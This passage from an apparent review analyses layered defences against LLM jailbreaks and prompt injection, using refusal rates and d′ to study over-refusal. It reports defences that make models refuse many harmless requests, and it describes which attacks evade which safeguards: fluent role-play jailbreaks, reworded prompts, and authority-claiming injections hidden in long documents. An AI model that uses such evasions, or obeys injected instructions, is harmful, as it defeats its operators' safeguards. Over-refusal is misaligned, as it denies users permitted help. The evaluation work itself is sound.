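| None | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Reminder to act responsibly | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
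| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Description in place of the image | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Part of the image masked | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Long and colleagues conclude that reminders and training mainly cause a safety shift, that rewriting improves discrimination, and that noise does little. They report the same pattern in three other models that take images and in the text-only Llama 3.1 8B. The division is a matter of degree, though, because the reminder raised the refusal probability by 12 points for harmful requests and 6 for harmless ones, which also widened the gap between them.

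A bigger problem is that the model doesn't behave as these probabilities suggest. The undefended model gave harmless requests an average refusal probability of 41%, but it refused only 3% of them when it had to answer. For harmful requests, the average probability was 60%, but it refused 10%. Long and colleagues found only a moderate rank correlation, 0.59, between how many harmful requests each defence stopped under the two methods. The model's actual answers are therefore better evidence about combinations of defences.

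### Two bell curves and a threshold

In a hypothetical example, each request has a score for how harmful it appears, and the model refuses any request that scores above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with a mean of 0, and those of harmful requests follow one with a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 1.5, the model refuses 69.1% of harmful requests and 6.7% of harmless ones.

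Adding a defence that lowers the threshold by 0.5 raises refusals of harmful requests by 15 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 9. Adding a second defence that lowers it by another 0.5 raises refusals of harmful requests by only 9 points and refusals of harmless ones by 15. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then in 100,000 requests the second defence stops 9 more harmful ones and refuses about 15,000 more harmless ones.

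Suppose instead that the second defence leaves the threshold alone and moves the harmful curve 0.5 further from the harmless one.

| System | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused if the threshold is reset to refuse 6.7% of harmless ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 69.1% | 6.7% | 69.1% |
| One defence lowers the threshold | 84.1% | 15.9% | 69.1% |
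| Two defences lower the threshold | 93.3% | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| One lowers the threshold, one moves the curves apart | 93.3% | 15.9% | 84.1% |

Both combinations let through 6.7% of harmful requests, so they are equally good if judged by attack success alone. Two threshold-lowering defences even beat the independence prediction of 8.2% (0.159 × 0.159 / 0.309). But the same calculation for harmless requests gives a refusal rate of 24.2%, and the pair refuses 30.9%. If the threshold is reset to restore the original false refusal rate, attack success also returns to its original level.

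A standard measure from signal detection theory separates the two effects. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals. If H is the share of harmful requests refused and F the share of harmless ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. In the example, d′ = 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2, the distance between the two means. Lowering the threshold leaves d′ unchanged. The formula can also be turned round to estimate what a system would catch at another false refusal rate, provided that both curves really are bell-shaped and equally wide.

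Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with 72 system prompts. Every model was more willing to refuse under prompts that emphasised refusal than under prompts that emphasised answering. The average d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, was 2.36 with vague safety instructions and 2.41 with detailed ones that included a rule for doubtful cases, a difference that could be due to chance. But the detailed instructions clearly lowered the threshold for refusing. A model with the average values would refuse 75% of harmful requests and 4.6% of harmless ones under vague instructions, and 80% and 5.8% under detailed ones. The three newest commercial models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so their individual scores are unreliable, but the pattern also held for the ten open models tested on 850.

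This supports the view that reminders mostly shift models towards refusing. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) likewise found that prompts emphasising safety made models refuse more harmless requests. But a prompt can also help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), Llama 2 7B answered 94% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions when instructed to reflect first, up from 86%, without becoming less safe. The content of a prompt seems to matter more than the mere use of one.

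### What the combinations did

Long and colleagues tested their combinations on two sets of requests with images. The first had 634 harmful MM-SafetyBench requests whose dangerous words appear only in the image, and 450 harmless requests from another source. The second, from MOSSBench, had 196 clearly harmful requests and 240 harmless ones chosen because they might provoke a mistaken refusal. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I am sorry", so a harmful request counted as answered did not necessarily produce anything dangerous.

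One pair combined the reminder to act responsibly with fine-tuning. Both are shift defences in Long and colleagues' scheme. The table compares the pair's results with the independence prediction, adjusted as before for requests that the undefended model already refuses.

| Model and test | Harmful requests answered (predicted) | Harmless requests refused (predicted) | d′ without defences → with both |
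|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, MM-SafetyBench | 44% (75%) | 7% (7%) | 0.50 → 1.63 |
| 13B, MM-SafetyBench | 65% (79%) | 4% (3%) | 0.60 → 1.37 |
| 7B, MOSSBench | 39% (40%) | 28% (13%) | 0.80 → 0.86 |
| 13B, MOSSBench | 26% (39%) | 38% (16%) | 1.23 → 0.95 |

The 7B model's results on MOSSBench show why attack success alone isn't enough to judge a defence. The pair stopped almost exactly as many harmful requests as independence predicts, but it refused more than twice as many harmless ones. Its false refusal rate was 28%. At that rate, the bell-curve formula suggests the undefended model would refuse 59% of harmful requests, close to the pair's 61%, and the fine-tuned model without the reminder would refuse 72%. These are extrapolations from small samples, but they give no reason to think the combination recognises harm better than its parts.

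A benchmark with no harmless requests can't distinguish recognising harm better from simply refusing more. Long and colleagues also tested the pair of defences on JailbreakV-28K, a collection of jailbreaks for models that take images. The 13B model answered 29% of them, against a predicted 30%, so the two defences appear to add up almost perfectly. But with the same defences, the model also refused 38% of the harmless requests in MOSSBench.

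On MM-SafetyBench, however, the reminder and the fine-tuning together stopped far more harmful requests than expected from two threshold shifts, with hardly any extra false refusals. The distance between the two sets of refusal probabilities grew from 0.50 to 0.63. Perhaps the combination taught the model to look for danger in the image, or perhaps the harmless requests were so ordinary that the model seldom refused them even at a lower threshold. A d′ calculated from one pair of rates can't separate these explanations, because the real curves may not be bell-shaped. Separating them would require testing the same system at several thresholds.

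Other combinations of similar defences gained less. On MOSSBench, the 13B model refused 52% of harmful requests and 8% of harmless ones when given only examples of refusals. Adding the reminder raised these figures to 58% and 15%. Combining two rewriting defences on the 7B model stopped 20% of harmful requests, no more than either did alone, though it kept false refusals at 2%.

Long and colleagues expect combining defences of different kinds to give a better balance. (Confusingly, they call these combinations "intra-mechanism" and combinations of the same kind "inter-mechanism".) The table shows the results on the 7B model of adding a rewriting defence, which states the purpose of the request, to each of two shift defences. Each cell gives the harmful requests refused, then the harmless requests refused.

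| Defence on the 7B model | MM-SafetyBench | MOSSBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 12%, 4% | 32%, 4% |
| Reminder and stated purpose | 36%, 3% | 51%, 14% |
| Fine-tuning | 20%, 5% | 50%, 12% |
| Fine-tuning and stated purpose | 28%, 3% | 43%, 22% |

On MM-SafetyBench, the combinations improved both figures, as Long and colleagues' account predicts. On MOSSBench, adding the stated purpose to the fine-tuned model made both figures worse. With the reminder, the fine-tuned model stopped more harmful requests, but d′ fell from 1.28 to 1.11, so a lower threshold for refusing could account for the gain.

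The largest failure came from replacing the image with a description and adding the reminder. When the researchers asked the 13B model whether it would refuse, this combination looked like the best of their main examples, because it had the greatest distance (0.68) and lowered the average refusal probability for harmless requests to 0.30. But when the model had to answer the same kind of request, it refused 20% of the harmless ones, up from 3% without defences. The 7B model refused 75%. Few developers would accept that in exchange for more refusals of harmful requests, but Long and colleagues' summary score still puts the defended 7B model ahead of the undefended one, by 0.60 to 0.52, because it averages the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered.

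### Applying the account to filters and trained models

Liu and colleagues' self-trained models don't fit Long and colleagues' classification of training as a shift. On Llama 3.1 8B, self-play raised d′ from 1.69 to 2.31 in the recommended version, probably because the training also rewarded the defender for answering harmless prompts. These d′ values are calculated from resistance to WildJailbreak attacks and refusals of harmless prompts written to look harmful. The version without private reasoning let through only 2.4% of attacks, but it refused 47.2% of the harmless prompts and its d′ was lower, at 2.05. At that false refusal rate, the recommended version would let through an estimated 1.2% of attacks.

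Alotaibi and Ahmed's refusal-priming prompt fits the account better. It cut the rewriting attack's success from 22% to 7%, but it also made Vicuna refuse so many more harmless prompts that d′ fell from 2.18 to 1.76. By the same formula, undefended Vicuna would let through about 3% of the attacks if its threshold were low enough to refuse 39% of harmless prompts, as it does with the priming prompt. The prompt's apparent advantage over the other safeguards may come entirely from refusing more.

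Thornton's stack shows both effects. The weak steering that made the trained model less safe left d′ at 0.41, because the model also refused fewer harmless prompts, as it would after a pure shift towards answering. Stronger steering, at α = 2, raised d′ to 1.15, so it probably did more than lower the threshold for refusing. When Thornton combined training with the classifier, attack success matched the independence prediction, but the system refused 46% of harmless prompts instead of the predicted 59%. The combination was therefore better than attack success alone suggested, though the difference in refusals is about 7 prompts in a test of 50.

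These calculations treat every failed attack as a refusal, but many jailbreaks fail because the disguise garbles the request. They also depend on which harmless prompts a study used. The d′ values are useful for comparing systems within one test, but not for ranking Thornton's stack against Liu and colleagues' models.

For separate filters, the account is only an interpretation. It places every request on a single scale of apparent harmfulness, but each filter has a scale of its own, and two filters can both be right about different requests. Suppose a system averages the scores of two equally good filters. If the scores have a correlation ρ among harmful requests and the same correlation among harmless ones, then

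combined d′ = d′ × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

Two filters that each have a d′ of 2 have a combined d′ of 2.83 if their scores are uncorrelated, and 2.31 if the correlation ρ is 0.5. At a false refusal rate of 6.7%, each filter alone catches 69.1% of harmful requests. Together they catch 90.8% if their scores are uncorrelated and 79.1% if ρ is 0.5. The second filter adds nothing only when ρ is 1. Two defences of the same kind can therefore improve discrimination if they make different mistakes.

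Anthropic's tests come closest to showing that a combined defence recognises harm better rather than just refusing more. The average of the probe and the larger classifier beat either one alone at the same refusal rate, so a lower threshold can't explain the gain. Luo and Han's results can't be checked this way, because for most combinations they measured answer quality rather than how many harmless requests the system refused at a matched setting.

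A fixed pair of curves also doesn't describe an attacker who adapts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed's genetic search got past the middle-layer probe, it in effect moved the harmful curve to the left. A comparison at equal false refusal rates therefore holds only for the attacks tested.

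## The same defence on different models, attacks and texts

How well a defence works also depends on the kind and length of text it checks and on the model it protects. A defence may do worse in a new test because of the detector, the protected model or the test itself. These causes need different remedies, so it matters what the researchers changed and held constant.

### Kind of text

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several detectors on 694 prompts from three public collections of harmful requests, prompt injections and harmless prompts. They then tested the detectors in four settings:

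- Familiar prompts: 149 prompts held back from the same three collections.
- Plain requests: harmful requests from HarmBench, mixed with ordinary instructions.
- Lookalikes: prompt injections, mixed with harmless prompts from NotInject, a collection whose prompts contain words common in attacks, such as "ignore" and "system".
- Standard injections: nearly 4,000 prompts from a public benchmark, half of them injections.

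The simplest detector scores a prompt by the words and word pairs in it. Another converts the prompt into numbers that represent its meaning and classifies those. The researchers fine-tuned two small language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, for the task. They also tested LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner for prompt injection, without retraining it. The table gives the share of attacks each detector caught when it was allowed to flag 5% of harmless prompts.

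| Setting | Word counts | Meaning | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompts | 62% | 71% | 96% | 94% | 27% |
| Plain requests | 28% | 41% | 58% | 52% | 21% |
| Lookalikes | 54% | 10% | 35% | 60% | 0.3% |
| Standard injections | 15% | 24% | 31% | 29% | 33% |

The detectors stayed the same from row to row, so the differences come from the test. LLM Guard had the highest catch rate on standard injections but caught only 1 of 339 attacks among the lookalikes, because it gave too many of the harmless prompts high scores. It also did poorly on plain requests, but this is less of a failure, because they ask outright for something harmful without trying to override any instructions, so an injection scanner has little to detect.

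The table makes the detectors look better than they would be in use, because Akinrele and Gowda found the 5% threshold separately for each setting. They also tested the detectors with thresholds chosen in advance, as a developer would have to, and measured the results by macro-F1, which averages a score for attacks with one for harmless prompts. LLM Guard scored 0.72 on standard injections and 0.45 on lookalikes, where random guessing would score about 0.5. The word-count detector did best on the lookalikes, at 0.81. DeBERTa's 60% in the table is an unreliable average, because its catch rate varied widely between three versions trained on different random selections of the same data.

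A small change to the detector could also improve its results on some prompts and make them much worse on others. The researchers added a few flags to the word-count detector for phrases typical of attacks. With 10% false alarms allowed, the flags raised its catch rate from 68% to 80% on familiar prompts but cut it from 75% to 14% on the lookalikes. The training data probably had too few harmless prompts containing such phrases for the detector to learn that they are weak evidence of an attack.

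### Length

In many applications, an injection is a few sentences in a document of thousands of tokens. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the developers of Self-RedTeam) tested injections in academic papers, CVs, code changes and email threads. Its main attack is a message that falsely claims to come from someone in authority and tells the model what to conclude, for example that a paper deserves a high score.

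To isolate the effect of length, the researchers varied how much of a paper they supplied while keeping the injection and the model the same. They compared two defences that had done well on short texts. PromptLocate uses a detector called DataSentinel to find the injected passage, then removes it. MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to ignore instructions in outside text.

| Text supplied | No added defence | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
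|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

The attack almost always worked on the undefended model, whatever the length, so the added text mainly weakened the defences. The last row probably understates this effect, because its figures for PromptLocate and MetaSecAlign equal their averages over all four kinds of document. The benchmark's separate results for full papers are 56% and 100%.

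MetaSecAlign is itself a model trained to resist attacks, but its resistance did not carry over to long texts. On three older benchmarks with short texts, attacks had succeeded against it at most 1% of the time. The researchers suggest that the extra text dilutes the signal that the defence relies on, or that the position of the injection changes its influence, but they did not test either explanation. On a set of real CVs, the attack succeeded 42% of the time without a defence and 100% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

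Detectors did badly on the long documents too. The table gives each detector's range of results across the four kinds of document, based on the 400 documents the researchers generated with GPT-5.

| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Injected documents missed |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| Prompt Guard | 0–4% | 37–98% |
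| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% |

Of the four other detectors, two flagged every document and two flagged none. DataSentinel flagged more than half of the harmless documents of each kind, so the results of PromptLocate, which depends on it, look less attractive. Prompt Guard 2's false alarm rates are also far above the 1% in Meta's own benchmark.

*LongPIBench* has no matching false alarm and miss rates for shorter versions of these documents, so it doesn't prove that length caused the detectors' errors. An experiment with segments does suggest that length matters. The researchers cut each document into pieces, checked the pieces separately and flagged the document if any piece looked suspicious. Smaller pieces led to fewer misses but many more false alarms. This is what one would expect. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, independently, it will flag

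1 − 0.99^40 = 33%

of harmless documents with 40 pieces. A false alarm rate that is acceptable for a chat message can therefore be far too high for a long paper.

### Attacks written in ordinary language

Some defences depend on an attack having a particular form. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) identified what each of six defences assumes about attacks and predicted what would happen if that assumption were false. They then tried 100 jailbreaks from public sources on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. These jailbreaks are fluent prompts that work through their meaning, for instance by setting up a story or a role, and contain no strings of stray characters.

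The table covers the five defences they tested on single prompts. Without a defence, the jailbreaks succeeded 13.3% of the time on average.

| Defence | How it works | What it assumes | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Blocks improbable text | Attacks are improbable text | 11.5% |
| SmoothLLM | Alters random characters in ten copies and takes a majority vote on the results | Small alterations break the attack | 15.2% |
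| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and checks what is left | The attack is a passage added at the end | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides 30% of the words in seven copies and has the model fill them in | Filling in the words removes the attack | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewords seven copies and takes a majority vote | Rewording breaks the attack but keeps the meaning | 16.0% |

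None of these assumptions holds for an attack that depends on the meaning of the whole prompt. The perplexity test flagged none of the prompts at any of five thresholds. Erase-and-Check gave the same attack success rate whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning also leaves this kind of attack intact.

Here the attack changed. The defences did what their designers intended, which was mostly to stop strings like those from GCG. Even a detector that judges meaning can fail more often when the attack changes. The failure rate of Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model rose from 3% to 19% when the attacker could reword the request.

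Pratap and colleagues also claim that defences often make models less safe, because attacks succeeded more often in 11 of the 30 pairings of a model with a defence than on the model alone. But five of those 11 pairings used the perplexity filter or Erase-and-Check, which can only block prompts, so random variation in the answers or grading errors probably explain those five increases. The largest of the five was 11 percentage points, on DeepSeek-R1. The study's main example of harm, an increase from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM on Microsoft's Phi-4, is only slightly larger.

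The sixth defence monitors a conversation and raises an alarm when evidence of harm builds up over several messages. The researchers tested it on attacks that spread a request over four messages. It raised an alarm in 12.1% of the conversations in which the attack succeeded and in 15.1% of those in which it failed. They treat the second figure as a false alarm rate, but those conversations were also attacks, so it is weak evidence of how often harmless users would trigger an alarm.

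The monitor was poor at predicting which attacks worked, at least in the version Pratap and colleagues built. The original design didn't specify how to add up the evidence, and its developers reported stopping 93% of attacks on another benchmark. The new study has no results for the same conversations without the monitor, so we can't tell how much protection it gave. It does show a large drop in the models' own resistance. Four of the six refused all 100 single prompts, but the four-message attacks succeeded against those four between 5% and 76% of the time.

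### Wording and speed

*Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) examined how well different families of defence cover OWASP's list of risks for applications that use language models. Maiorano set up four small test servers that imitate such an application. The first had no defences. The second had a filter that refuses prompts containing phrases from known jailbreaks. The third had usage limits, which capped the length of answers, restricted the choice of model and allowed at most five requests a second. The fourth had the filter and the usage limits, required a login for its tools, and removed passwords and personal data from messages.

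A program sent 17 kinds of attack to each server. The table counts the responses that revealed a weakness.

| Threat | No defence | Phrase filter | Usage limits | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaked system prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaked sensitive information | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlimited use of resources | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Unprotected tools | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

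Usage limits don't check what a prompt asks for. Maiorano explains that they seemed to stop jailbreaks and leaks because the test program sent requests so quickly that the server began rejecting them. When he ran a larger set of 60 prompts without slowing down, the servers with usage limits blocked 98% to 100% of them. Usage limits alone blocked none when he kept below five requests a second.

The phrase filter also did poorly on the larger set, blocking only 4 of 20 jailbreaks in their original wording. After Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded each one five times, the filter blocked 5 of 100. For attempts to extract the system prompt, it went from blocking 2 of 8 to 0 of 40. Some decline was almost certain, because Maiorano had told Gemini to avoid words that give an attack away. But the filter missed most jailbreaks even before the rewording, so it scored perfectly in the first test because its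 phrases matched that test's six prompts well.

Usage limits had a block rate of 0% both before and after rewording. They had no protection to lose, so the unchanged rate doesn't support Maiorano's conclusion that they resist it. These tests kept the defences the same and changed the attacker's wording or speed.

Maiorano also put Gemini behind the full set of defences and found the same block rates as with the phrase filter alone. He takes this to mean that Gemini's safety training added nothing measurable on these prompts. But the test counted a prompt as blocked only if the server returned a fixed refusal message or an error code, so it probably missed refusals in Gemini's own words. A test of combined defences has to be able to detect the effect of each one. Maiorano acknowledges that his design can't separate the effects of individual defences from interactions between them. For the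 phrase filter and the usage limits, the fourth measurement needed to do this would come from a server with only those two defences, and he didn't test one.

### The protected model

The same defence can also help one model much more than another. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) attacked seven open models and tested four defences on two of them, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 20 prompts, of which half disguised the request with a code or odd spelling and half used role-play.

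| Defence | Attack success, Mistral 7B | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
| Keyword filter | 35% | 25% |
| Reminder to refuse harmful requests | 10% | 5% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 60% | 5% |
| Filter for unusual text | 50% | 45% |

The effect of paraphrasing varied most. It cut successful attacks on Llama from 9 to 1, but on Mistral they rose from 10 to 12. The rise on Mistral could easily be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between 12 successes on Mistral and 1 on Llama.

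One possible reason is that paraphrasing removes a prompt's disguise but leaves the model to refuse the request, so it would do little for a model with little safety training. In the study's main tests, Llama 3.1 8B answered none of 50 plain harmful requests, while Mistral answered 46%. Niloy and Rahaman suggest instead that paraphrasing may remove wording that would have prompted a refusal, but they didn't test this.

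The defence wasn't quite the same in the two cases, however, because each model paraphrased its own prompts. Llama may have been better at paraphrasing, or it may have refused to paraphrase some prompts. The change could therefore come from the protected model, the paraphraser, or both.

The scoring is also a problem, because it counted any answer of at least 50 characters as a successful attack unless it contained a listed refusal phrase, and the list didn't include versions with curly apostrophes. In the main tests, this turned at least 49 of Llama's refusals into successes. A judge that assessed the answers' content put Llama's overall attack success rate at 18.4%, compared with 40.8% under the phrase list. The researchers scored the defences only with the phrase list, so part of the fall from 45% to 5% may be a change in how Llama worded or punctuated its refusals.

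The reminder reduced attack success by 80% and 89% on the two models. A similar reminder reduced it much less in Luo and Han's tests, which used other models, stronger attacks and more tries per goal. Niloy and Rahaman didn't measure how many harmless requests the reminder made the models refuse.

The audit by Pratap and colleagues is a larger comparison, with 100 prompts per model. Self-Denoised Smoothing lowered attack success on IBM's Granite 4.1 from 56% to 28%, but on Phi-4 attack success rose from 24% to 36%. The fall on Granite is unlikely to be chance, but the rise on Phi-4 may be. The other four models refused every prompt even without the defence, so it could not lower attack success further. Averages over several models can hide these differences. Luo and Han's recommended combinations did well on newer models overall, but one attack still succeeded on 57% of goals against one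 of those models.

In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, published a ranking of commercial models. Its search found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol but hundreds in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The search was fixed, so extra effort against the weaker models can't explain the difference, and the difference is far too large to be luck. The attacks in that search are clearly much less useful against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

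A real attacker would change the search when it failed, so a fixed search that finds nothing doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak or show how much work an adaptive attacker would need to find one. The hundreds of universal jailbreaks found in the other models may be variations on a few ideas, so the count may overstate the number of separate weaknesses. A ranking of whole products can't show whether a good result comes from the model's training or from the detectors around it.

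Results for GPT-5.6 vary widely between tests. Fewer than 4% of prompt injections from OpenAI's GPT-Red succeeded against it. In *LongPIBench*, the message that falsely claims authority succeeded 61% of the time on average. Without any injection, the model reached the attacker's preferred conclusion 8% of the time.

The model's training on attacks from GPT-Red probably accounts for part of the gap. The new benchmark also put the document in the user's message, where legitimate instructions normally appear. Most of its attacks tried to influence a judgement, such as whether to approve a code change. A model might resist an order to send private data to a stranger and still accept a false statement that a senior engineer has approved the change.

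### How a pair's overlap changes

If each defence's misses change with the setting, so does the benefit of combining two defences. Akinrele and Gowda measured this for RoBERTa and a set of handwritten rules that flag signs such as attempts to cancel earlier instructions or imitate system messages. With 5% false alarms, adding the rules raised RoBERTa's catch rate on the lookalikes from 35% to 44% but left it at 31% on standard injections. With 10% false alarms, the rules lowered the catch rate on the lookalikes from 57% to 53%. These differences are no larger than the variation between training runs, but they don't support treating the pair as complementary in general.

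Text length could have a much larger effect on PromptLocate and MetaSecAlign combined. *LongPIBench* didn't test the pair, but we can roughly predict how it would do from their separate results if we assume that PromptLocate works equally well in front of either model. For abstracts, MetaSecAlign stops every attack, so adding PromptLocate wouldn't help. For full papers, MetaSecAlign stops none, so the pair would do no better than PromptLocate's 56%.

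For emails, 45% of attacks succeed against PromptLocate and 40% against MetaSecAlign, so adding either defence to the other could stop more attacks. If the two worked independently, 19% or 26% of attacks would succeed against the combination, depending on which of two conflicting figures for the undefended model, 97% or 70%, is right.

A mixture of texts can also make defences fail together, as the mixture of attacks did for Luo and Han's output guards. Suppose half the documents are abstracts and half are full papers. Of the attacks that would otherwise work, PromptLocate lets through 14% in abstracts and 56% in full papers, or 35% on average. MetaSecAlign lets through 0% and 100%, or 50% on average. Multiplying the averages gives 17.5%, but 28% of attacks get past both defences because both are weaker on full papers. The correlation r is about 0.44.

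Attackers can often choose the setting. Someone who submits a paper for review decides how long it is, so in the example above an attacker would send the full paper, which raises the attack's success rate from 28% to 56%.
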